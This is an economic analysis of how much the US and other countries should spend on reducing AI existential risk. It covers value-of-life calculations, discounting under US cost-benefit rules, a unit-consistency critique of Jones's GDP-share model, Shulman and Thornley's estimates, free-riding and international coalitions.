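A simple model shows where the flat rate stops working. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over the rest of their life, and an extra 1% of wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. The most they would pay to remove a risk p is

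wealth × (1 − e^(−p × VSL ÷ wealth)).

| Risk removed | At the flat rate | What this person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| 1% | $142,000 | $137,000 |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $1.02 million |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $1.94 million |
| 100% | $14.2 million | $2.0 million |

A flat value of a statistical life (VSL) is almost exactly right for risk reductions of up to about 1%, and most AI safety programs are expected to reduce risk by far less. The ordinary VSL is most reliable for small risks, so Posner was wrong to value lives at only $50,000 when the risk was below one in a million.

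One person can borrow against future income to pay $137,000 now, but a whole country can't do this as easily. If all 340 million Americans tried at once, they would need about $47 trillion, more than the US produces in a year. For cuts in risk as large as a percentage point, a country's income matters more than its VSL, so Jones calculates what share of that income to spend.

It is less clear whether adding up individual deaths gives the right total for extinction. A roofer who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects their children, friends and town to survive them. In an extinction they would all die too, so the roofer would lose more than the extra pay accounts for. But an ordinary death also harms the people left behind. A parent may want extra pay for a risky job partly because an accident would leave the family without an income, and that reason doesn't apply to extinction, which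 would leave no family to support. These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. Most people would probably say that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, but a wage study can't confirm it.

Governments' actions suggest that they care less. Chevalier points out that $750,000 per American life is very low compared with official values, although the public supports asteroid defense. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do it, and 60% wanted it to be a top priority. Europe spends about half as much per person as the US, and other countries spend hardly anything. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities and so don't push for more spending.

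The asteroid figures can't show which explanation is right, because they mainly show the price the US paid. A government that buys protection at $750,000 a life might also have been willing to pay $10 million. Chevalier infers the value the US places on a life from this price by assuming constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion would have bought just as much safety. If so, the US passed up more protection at the same low price. But if the first half of the risk was much cheaper to remove than the rest would be, stopping there may have been sensible. Chevalier acknowledges that worse returns would raise the implied value, but thinks spending is probably low even so.

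She also objects that a car's airbag protects the person who pays for it, while spending to prevent extinction protects foreigners too. Americans are just as safe whether or not anyone else benefits, so the spending is worth as much to them. But the shared benefit gives each country a reason to wait for another to pay.

Workers can also learn roughly how many roofers die each year, but no comparable figure exists for the risk from AI. People may pay more to avoid a danger they can't measure, or they may ignore it. The VSL is a reasonable starting point for small cuts in AI risk. For larger cuts, an analysis should show how its results change if the value per life is several times higher or lower.

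### The current American rules

The president, not Congress, requires most US agencies to compare costs and benefits. In 1981, Ronald Reagan required that a regulation's benefits outweigh its costs. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866, which is still in force, replaced this in 1993 with the slightly softer requirement that benefits justify costs. Courts do not enforce the order, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, so an agency that skips the analysis answers only to the president.

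The instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, lowering the discount rate to 2%, giving more weight to benefits for poorer people and making it easier to count effects abroad. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Kip Viscusi, an economist known for research on the VSL, recounts that he reviewed the draft and wanted a higher rate, separate figures for domestic benefits and no extra weight for benefits to poorer people. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

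Under the older version, agencies should calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. For a catastrophe decades away, the discount rate can matter more than the VSL. The next table shows what preventing one death in the future is worth today, starting from $14.2 million.

| When the death would occur | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $11.6 million | $10.6 million | $7.2 million |
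| In 30 years | $7.8 million | $5.9 million | $1.9 million |
| In 60 years | $4.3 million | $2.4 million | $245,000 |

If a program paid for today prevented deaths in 60 years at $500,000 each, it would easily pass a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2% or 3% but fail at 7%. Raising the VSL as incomes grow would reduce the effect of discounting. The discount rate matters much less to someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years.

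The 2003 version also focuses on people in the US, so the AI figure to use is the $170,000 in the table, not the $7,000.

Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule requiring AI companies to test their models. Circular A-94 covers government spending, such as grants for safety research, and attracts far less attention. When OMB revised both in 2023, it received 4,492 comments on the draft of A-4 and 50 on the draft of A-94, according to Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. As of May 2025, the new A-94 was still in place even though it closely resembled the withdrawn A-4. Robinson, who has worked on these analyses for over 40 years, adds that agencies often ignore the guidance. Many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some don't quantify the benefits.

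Executive Order 14192 creates a bigger obstacle for an AI safety rule. An agency that proposes a new regulation has to identify at least ten to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's cost. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that this effectively makes agencies compare a rule's costs with the savings from repeals instead of with its benefits. A rule that prevented a million deaths would need the same savings as an equally expensive rule that prevented none. But the order exempts regulations issued for national or homeland security, and it lets the director of OMB exempt others. An AI rule might qualify, depending on which agency wrote it and why.

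Repealing rules has become easier. An October 2025 memo cut OMB's review of deregulatory measures from 90 days to 28, or 14 for rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. Shapiro (2025) says in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that this leaves almost no time to examine the economic effects.

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in a rule on emissions from gas turbines, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. News outlets ran headlines accusing the agency of valuing human life at zero dollars. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency still considers the health effects but isn't monetizing them for now.

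Arnold & Porter thinks the critics exaggerated the legal effect. The Clean Air Act mostly requires the EPA to set limits based on what protects health or what technology can achieve, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider costs when setting the main air quality standards. The dollar figures were never the legal basis for those limits, but they did affect what officials and voters saw. Fraas and colleagues expect health to become less prominent in decisions now that only the costs are stated in dollars. Economists outside the government still estimate the harm in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing vehicle and power plant standards will cause about $780 billion of harm.

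The EPA's reasoning would apply even more strongly to AI. If decades of research on soot leave too much uncertainty for a dollar figure, no estimate of AI risk could justify one, yet the analysis would still include the full cost to AI companies. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that agencies have always handled uncertainty by publishing ranges, and that the 2003 circular calls for the full range of possible results. For AI, a range that reflected the uncertainty would run from far below the $14.2 million limit to several times that amount.

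## Working out what share of national income to spend

A cost-benefit test can show whether a single program is worth funding, but not how large the whole budget should be, because each program that goes ahead leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In 2025, Jones tried to calculate the total. In his baseline case, people who care nothing about future generations should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade on reducing the existential risk from AI.

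That figure is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. If costs and benefits are measured in the same units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. There is still a good argument for spending far more than today, but it depends on different assumptions about what the money achieves.

### The Covid comparison

Jones compares AI risk with the Covid pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might make sense.

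Jones doesn't rely heavily on this. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In 2020, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, he and two colleagues calculated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid all the deaths.

Because the sacrifice was short, the comparison supports a smaller annual share when spending lasts longer. If 4% of one year's GDP is a reasonable response to a 0.3% risk, a 1% risk justifies about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The comparison also leaves out how much the sacrifice achieved, and 1.3 million Americans died despite it.

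His other starting point is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within two decades, that is 5% of GDP a year or slightly more. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

### The model

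A typical American divides income, y, between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. This goes on for a period of T years, and at the end of it AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or never does. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings during the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts that value because it comes later.

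The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. The person should spend more on safety as long as the right side is larger. If it is smaller even for the first dollar, they should spend nothing.

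For the risk itself, Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Part of the initial risk, δ₀, remains however much people spend. The rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises, so each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. The number α controls how fast the risk shrinks. Jones sets it using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety.

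| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Years until the danger comes (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| How fast extra consumption loses its value (θ) | 2 | Fixed |
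| Discount rate | 1% a year | Fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | None | Fixed |

With consumption of $56,000 a year per person, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones lowers this figure to account for a ten-year delay. Someone aged 40 with 40 years to live will have only 30 left by then, which reduces the value to $7.5 million. Discounting reduces it further to about $6.8 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption.

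The values used for φ and ξ are assumptions. Together they imply that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's slides from August 2025.

### The published results

At the baseline values, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. If people also value a future population as large as today's, the share is 29.5%.

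Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five inputs at random from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 12.8% of the simulations.

The zeros occur when the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate test is that people should spend nothing if

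ξ × T × W < 1,

where W is what a person would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. At baseline, W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6. With an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. In both cases the right amount is nothing, so even as published, the model doesn't treat every existential risk as a reason to spend.

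### Checking the units

Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of income. This spending removes two-thirds of that risk, so the person gives up about 1.6 years of income for safety worth 0.4 years.

Measured in dollars, the spending also costs more than it is worth. At an income of $56,000 a year, it costs about $88,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 even at the full $10 million per life. If the risk is half as large, the spending costs 0.83 years of income, but even eliminating the risk would be worth only 0.3 years.

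The likely cause is a mismatch between periods and years. A footnote in the paper treats one unit of income as everything a person earns over a period. The baseline period is ten years, so one unit is $560,000 and a $10 million life is worth about 18 units. The calculation instead uses 180, the life's value in years of income. Putting 180 into the first-order condition, with the adjustments for delay, reproduces the 15.8% exactly, along with the other published results.

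The same mismatch shows up in the test for spending nothing. Giving up 1% of income for ten years buys about ten times as much safety as doing it for one year, but also costs ten times as much. The factor T in the test accounts for the extra safety but not the extra cost. Without T, the left side is 0.3 instead of 3. A calculation without Jones's approximations gives 0.42, which means the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety.

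The result would still not hold if x were read as a single payment out of one year's income. Spending 15.8% would then be affordable, but it would buy only a tenth as much safety, and the first dollar would again return 42 cents.

The next table shows the return on the first dollar spent in each of Jones's cases when everything is measured in years. Spending is worthwhile only if that return is above $1.

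| Case | Published share of GDP | First dollar returns | Best share, same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| A fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| Four-fifths removable | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
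| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 | 0 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 | 0 |
| Future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | $1.27 | 2.7% |

Every case that counts only living people falls to zero, although one misses by just two cents.

The simulation results change just as much when the units are consistent. Spending nothing is then optimal in roughly 85% of simulations, up from 33.1%, so the claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP no longer holds. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, some spending is optimal in about half. Someone who doesn't know which simulation is right can average the return on the first dollar across all of them, which gives about 52 cents in the main set.

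Jones has said nothing publicly since that suggests a correction. The mismatch goes back at least to Jones's January 2025 draft, which has the same figures of 15.8% and 8.3%. The August slides repeat the simulation results, and Jones still writes in the abstract of the chapter published later that year that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. In a January 2026 interview, Gilson again reports the average of just over 8%. Chevalier raises several objections in a published comment on the paper, but not this one.

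Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, cited both the 1% and the 8% in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (May 2026). He described the 8% as the result of the baseline calibration, though it is the average of the simulations.

### What it would take to justify spending

With the other inputs at their baseline values, the first dollar pays for itself if the initial risk is about 2.4% or more. At a 1% risk, it would pay for itself if a life were worth about $24 million. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Jones published these same spending figures for risks of 0.5% and 1%, respectively.

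Those are high risks for a single decade. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply roughly a 0.8% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036, or about 2.2% if AI progresses rapidly. Those figures include catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Jones cites the higher medians from the survey of AI researchers, but most of those answers had no time limit.

How much each dollar reduces risk is the input that most deserves a second look. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about the paper ("ooms" are orders of magnitude), asked what Jones had assumed about it. For the United States, his baseline implies that the first 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk costs about $550 billion. That is more than five times Lewis's $100 billion, the most pessimistic of the estimates compared earlier, and over a thousand times Wiblin's.

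Jones's risk function can use those estimates instead. The following table keeps the 1% risk, the assumption that half of it can be removed, and the ten-year period. It uses consistent units and counts only 340 million Americans. Someone following it would spend until the last dollar produced exactly one dollar of benefit.

| Cost of the first 0.01-point cut | First dollar returns | Best spending per year | Share of US GDP |
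|---|---|---|---|
| $550 billion (Jones's baseline) | $0.42 | Nothing | 0 |
| $100 billion (Lewis) | $2.30 | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| $40 billion (Shulman and Thornley, cautious) | $5.80 | $340 billion | 1.1% |
| $8 billion (Shulman and Thornley, best estimate) | $29 | $130 billion | 0.4% |
| $300 million (Wiblin, high end) | $770 | $10 billion | 0.03% |

These estimates cover different dangers, and none was meant as the cost of the first cut in risk, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact shares. If spending barely reduces the risk, people should keep their money. If it works extremely well, a small amount removes nearly all the removable risk, and spending more would achieve little. The justified budget is largest between these extremes, but at a 1% risk it never exceeds about 1.3% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is. Spending at least 1% is right only if the first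 0.01-point cut costs between about $30 billion and $150 billion.

So the share of GDP worth spending on AI safety is a poor measure of how strong the case for it is. Someone who believes Wiblin's guess should want a much smaller budget than someone who believes Lewis's, but should be far more certain that the first $10 billion a year is worth spending.

Jones also has a shortcut that avoids the exponential function. He suggests that increasing safety spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying this responsiveness (0.01) by the 1% risk and the 180 years gives safety spending equal to 1.8% of consumption, or about 1.8% of GDP. The value of life is again measured in single years, so dividing by ten gives 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

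That is still a lot of money, and the assumption behind it is fairly modest. Wiblin's guess that doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk implies a responsiveness of about 0.0145. The shortcut never gives an answer of zero, because it assumes that every 1% increase in spending has the same effect, which makes the first few dollars enormously effective. Jones's full model instead assumes that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the thousandth billion. The answer could be nothing or tens of billions, depending on which assumption is closer to the truth. The diminishing returns that people expect in AI safety research fit the shortcut better.

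In the August slides, Jones ended with a more modest claim than the paper's, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. The corrected shortcut supports that much spending if the risk is about 2%, and a little over half as much if the risk is 1%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a separate model in which possible futures range from explosive growth to extinction. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, they conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify substantial investment in safety. With some inputs, the representative person in their model would prefer not to develop AI powerful enough to transform the economy.

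### Who would pay

Chevalier accepts the paper's main message that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, calling it seemingly "incontrovertible", but she points out that Jones doesn't say who should do the spending. His model has one representative person who pays the full cost and gets the full benefit. She suggests that the natural extension is for each national government to spend on behalf of its citizens in proportion to its GDP.

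Her objection about car airbags also applies to the Covid comparison. People who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country's willingness to pay for this kind of protection is weak evidence that it will pay for safety it has to share with everyone.

Chevalier warns that if the United States restricted AI development at home, countries with more to gain from quick economic benefits might not just wait for someone else to pay but take greater risks themselves, undoing some of the improvement. The money would then lower the risk by less than any estimate based on American policy alone.

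Chevalier compares the $0.75 million per American life implied by US asteroid defense with the matching figure in Jones's model, $7.5 million. Using the lower figure in his model reduces the baseline answer from 15.8% of national income to zero, even with the original units. Voters who have accepted that level of protection from asteroids may not support spending hundreds of billions on AI risk, though this doesn't show that $0.75 million is the right value. When she wrote in September 2025, the president and Congress had maintained planetary defense in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

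Jones described AI companies' position to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab reasons that slowing down alone wouldn't stop the race and that it may be safer than its rivals. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

Giving the labs more resources would not necessarily make AGI safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market.

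Jones's risk function also can't represent safety work that does harm, because in it risk can only fall as spending rises. A commenter on the forum post worried that suddenly spending $100 billion a year might leave the world in more danger than spending nothing, depending on who made the decisions.

Some of the cost can be lost output rather than budgeted spending. The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost output, and Jones's slides list slowing down AI development, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, among the ways to reduce the risk. If a country delayed a profitable AI system for safety reasons, the income it gave up would count toward the total. A large total is therefore easier to reach this way than through research grants, but harder for any government to control.

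### Adding some concern for foreigners

A follow-up paper, which its author summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps Jones's framework but drops the assumption that people care only about themselves. People in the model divide their income among their own consumption, foreign aid that saves lives today, and AI safety, which lowers the risk for all 8 billion people.

The author uses aid budgets to work out how much people care about strangers abroad. If a country gives up some consumption to save those strangers, it must place some value on their lives, and for consistency it should place the same value on saving them from AI. The author finds that this modest altruism raises the best amount of AI safety spending from Jones's 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. The author estimates that the United States now spends $1–2 billion a year, less than 0.01% of GDP.

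The 1.8% comes from the shortcut, so it has the same problem with units. If the altruistic part of the calculation also has this problem, the 4% becomes 0.4%, or about $124 billion a year.

Whether altruism should double the total depends heavily on the country. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. To double that, Americans would have to value the lives of the other 7.7 billion people at about $440,000 each. If aid saves lives at $5,000 each and the United States is content with the size of its aid budget, it implicitly values a foreign life at $5,000, which adds only about 1% to the American total. For a rich country of 5 million people, valuing each foreign life at just over $6,000 would double the total.

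The author thinks aid budgets greatly understate how much people care about others, and $440,000 is less than a twentieth of the figure US agencies use for Americans. Many voters might accept that ratio if asked. But then the argument relies on a moral judgment about foreigners, and no longer only on consistency with what the government already does.

The author notes that if someone gives foreigners nearly as much weight as themselves, the three-way choice becomes the donor's problem from earlier sections.

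## Making the case for one country's own citizens

A government can also ignore foreigners and ask only whether a program is worth its cost to the citizens who pay for it. Shulman and Thornley do this calculation for the United States.

### The American calculation

They expect their package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of people, the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

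0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The $7 million is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation was using for the value of a statistical life, and 7% is the highest discount rate in the official rules. With these inputs, the benefit is 1.6 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also make a cautious assumption about timing, that the government pays for everything on the first day and gets no extra safety until the end of the decade. If it paid $40 billion at the end of each year instead, the cost in today's money would fall to about $280 billion and the ratio would rise to 2.3.

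Some of the people saved in 2035 are not yet born. By the paper's estimate, about 80% of the American years of life saved would belong to people alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the $646 billion to $517 billion, which still exceeds $400 billion. This 20% deduction is probably too large, because the $646 billion is based on lives saved rather than years of life. Children born during the decade have the most years ahead of them, but they will be only about a tenth of the population.

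The margin is still thin. If we count only Americans alive today, the package must cut risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even, so it would not be worth its cost if the true cut were 0.05.

The ratio is much higher on the inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

| Inputs | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|
| Cautious version | 1.6 |
| Cut of 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | 8 |
| Also $11.8 million per life | 14 |
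| Also a 3% discount rate | 20 |

The first change accounts for most of the difference in the result, but it has the least evidence behind it. The other two come from official guidance.

They also check the result with health economists' numbers. At $100,000 per QALY and a 7% discount rate, the 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. If only people alive today count, the value falls to about $330 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test. At $50,000 per QALY it fails either way, although they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

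The calculation understates the benefit in two ways. It leaves out disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, which the same measures would also prevent. It also ignores that people may pay more to avoid some kinds of death than others. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

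### AI on its own

At most $10 billion of this money is for AI, with a similar sum for nuclear risk and about $300 billion for preventing pandemics.

The pandemic measures are worth their cost even without the argument about global catastrophe. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This calculation uses an observed frequency, and no equivalent exists for AI. Quoting the $646 billion as the value of AI safety therefore relies on the better-supported case for pandemic measures.

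To isolate AI, set the benefit equal to $10 billion and solve for the cut:

cut × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $10 billion

cut ≈ 0.000015, or 0.0015 percentage points.

That is about 1 in 65,000. Counting only Americans alive today raises the figure to 0.0019 percentage points. Using the current value of $14.2 million per life and a population of 340 million lowers it to about 0.0007 points at a 7% discount rate and 0.0005 at 3%.

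A proportional share of the package's effect would be 0.003 points, twice what the money needs to break even, but nobody has evidence for that share. It is easier to judge how much of the decade's AI risk the money would have to remove to break even, which depends on how large the risk is and how many people a catastrophe would kill.

| Source of the estimate | AI risk in a decade | Share of people killed | Break-even cut | Share of the risk to remove |
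|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, spread evenly | 1.05% | 5/9 | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts | 0.8% | 10% (the minimum) | 0.0085 points | 1.1% |
| Skeptics, spread evenly | 0.016% | Everyone | 0.00085 points | 5% |

Ten billion dollars over a decade is $1 billion a year. Philanthropists give about $500 million a year to AI safety, so this would triple the total, which equals 1.6 doublings. If Wiblin was right that each doubling removes about 1% of the risk, the money would remove about 1.6%. That is ten times the reduction needed to break even on Ord's estimate and one and a half times the reduction needed on the LEAP experts', but only a third of that needed on the skeptics'. With today's value of $14.2 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the spending almost breaks even on the skeptics' estimate as well.

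So an American government doesn't have to believe that AI is very likely to kill people, or that research is very effective, for $10 billion to be worth spending. But the spending would not be worthwhile if the risk were tiny and the program also did little to reduce it.

### Why population matters

Suppose a smaller country considered paying for the same measures by itself. The next table keeps the cautious inputs and changes only the population.

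| | United States, 330 million | 70 million people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected citizens saved by a 0.1-point cut | 181,500 | 38,500 | 5,500 |
| Value of that cut | $646 billion | $137 billion | $20 billion |
| Benefit ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Cut that justifies $10 billion for AI | 0.0015 points | 0.0073 points | 0.051 points |
| Most it should pay for a 0.003-point cut | $19 billion | $4.1 billion | $590 million |

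The full package fails for both of the smaller countries. The AI part might still pass for a country of 70 million, roughly Britain's population, because it would have to remove an expected 0.7% of the risk, using Ord's estimate. For a country of 10 million, it would have to remove nearly 5%.

A 0.003-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $59 to a citizen of any of the three countries. But a $10 billion program costs $30 per person in the United States, $143 in the mid-sized country and $1,000 in the small one.

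The table applies the American value of a statistical life to smaller countries. If the value for their citizens is half that, as European estimates suggest, every benefit in those columns is half as large as shown.

When a danger stays within a country's borders, protecting fewer people may also cost less. For example, a flood barrier for 10 million people may cost less than one for 330 million. An AI catastrophe would be global, so the cost of preventing it doesn't fall with a country's population.

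### Free-riding and coalitions

Shulman and Thornley point out that individuals, like countries, are tempted to free-ride, letting others provide the safety that everyone shares. Working for a safer world is in few people's interest, because whoever does it bears a large part of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to take it up, as was the case with climate policy in earlier decades.

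A program that costs more than it is worth to any one country may still be worth funding jointly. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion program that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so they should not fund it alone. Suppose the European Union joins, with 450 million people and half the American value per life. The cut is worth about $440 billion to Europeans, which brings the total to $1.09 trillion, more than the program costs. If everyone pays in proportion to what they gain, Americans pay about $595 billion and Europeans $405 billion, and both gain more than they pay.

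A member country of 10 million people would gain $9.8 billion from the program and pay $9 billion. If it dropped out and the others went ahead anyway, it would still gain the $9.8 billion but pay nothing. Every member has this incentive to leave, and once countries with about 90 million people in total have left, the program costs the remaining members more than it is worth to them.

The usual remedy is to make each promise conditional, so that no country pays unless enough others do. A country that drops out to save its share of the bill then risks losing the whole program. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, whom Shulman and Thornley cite, similarly argue that citizens may be willing to bear a cost only if they know that others will too. Conditional promises work best when each member matters to the outcome. A country of 10 million in a coalition of 780 million can be fairly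 sure that the others won't cancel the program if it drops out.

The United States is unusual because some AI safety measures are worth their full cost to Americans even if nobody else contributes. It can start alone and ask others to contribute, and any money they give lowers its cost per American life saved. But its willingness to act alone weakens its bargaining position.

### What a small state can do

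A country of 10 million shouldn't try to fund the world's AI safety research, but paying for research isn't its only option.

Diplomacy is cheap compared with research programs. Suppose the country spends $20 million a year for ten years on negotiators and technical experts, or $200 million in total. On the cautious inputs, this pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The country could achieve that by raising the chance of an international agreement by two percentage points, if the agreement would cut the risk by 0.05 points. It is uncertain whether its diplomats could raise the chance that much, but this is more plausible than removing 5% of the risk with a research budget.

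A country's expertise can also lead other countries to listen to it. Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. A little more money would not buy Britain the same access.

Some domestic rules mainly protect the country's own people, so free-riding isn't a problem. For example, the British government suspects that AI tools made possible an attack on the department that pays benefits and pensions. After the attack, ministers promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Britons will pay most of the cost of that rule and get most of the benefit.

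Other rules could make AI safer everywhere. If a company has to test a model before selling it in one country, it may find it simplest to sell the tested version to everyone. The company pays most of the direct cost, and people abroad get much of the benefit. This works only if the market is worth keeping. A company facing strict rules in a country of 10 million may just leave, though it would be less likely to do so if several small countries had the same rule.

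### If a rival takes the lead

A government might accept all of these calculations and still refuse to slow its own companies, because a rival could get ahead. American officials have often spoken this way. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the White House titled the AI plan it released that July "Winning the Race".

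One country's caution could make everyone less safe if a rival country is less careful. Even if no disaster occurs, the cautious country's citizens could lose wealth, influence and military security.

An invented example shows when the first worry is decisive. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the United States builds the most dangerous kind of AI first, and 8% if a rival does. The United States has an 80% chance of being first, so the total risk is

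(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 8%) = 5.6%.

Stricter rules would lower the American risk from 5% to 4% but slow American companies down. If their chance of being first falls to 70%, the total risk is 5.2%, and the rules have made Americans safer. If it falls to 60%, the total is 5.6%, the same as without the rules. If it falls to 50%, the total rises to 6%, and the rules have made Americans less safe.

The answer changes if the rival is no more dangerous than the United States is today. If the risk from the rival is 5% instead of 8%, stricter rules lower the total risk no matter how much of the lead is lost. The objection therefore depends on an assumption about how reckless the rival is, and people who raise it should state that assumption.

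The same calculation can include the second worry. If losing the race is as bad for Americans as an extra 2% risk of death, the ten-point fall in their chance of being first is as bad as an extra 0.2-point risk, and rules that cut the risk by 0.4 points are still worthwhile. They stop being worthwhile if losing is as bad as an extra 4% risk of death. People disagree a great deal about how bad losing would be, and the value of a statistical life doesn't help much, since it is based on jobs that don't put the worker's country at risk.

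The simplest reply from supporters of caution is that much safety work doesn't slow anyone down. The $10 billion would pay for research on controlling and governing AI systems. Published findings can lower the risk even if the rival wins. In the example, a technique that took half a point off both countries' risk would lower the total by half a point whichever country won. The rivalry objection applies to pauses and costly rules, but it is a poor reason to refuse research grants.

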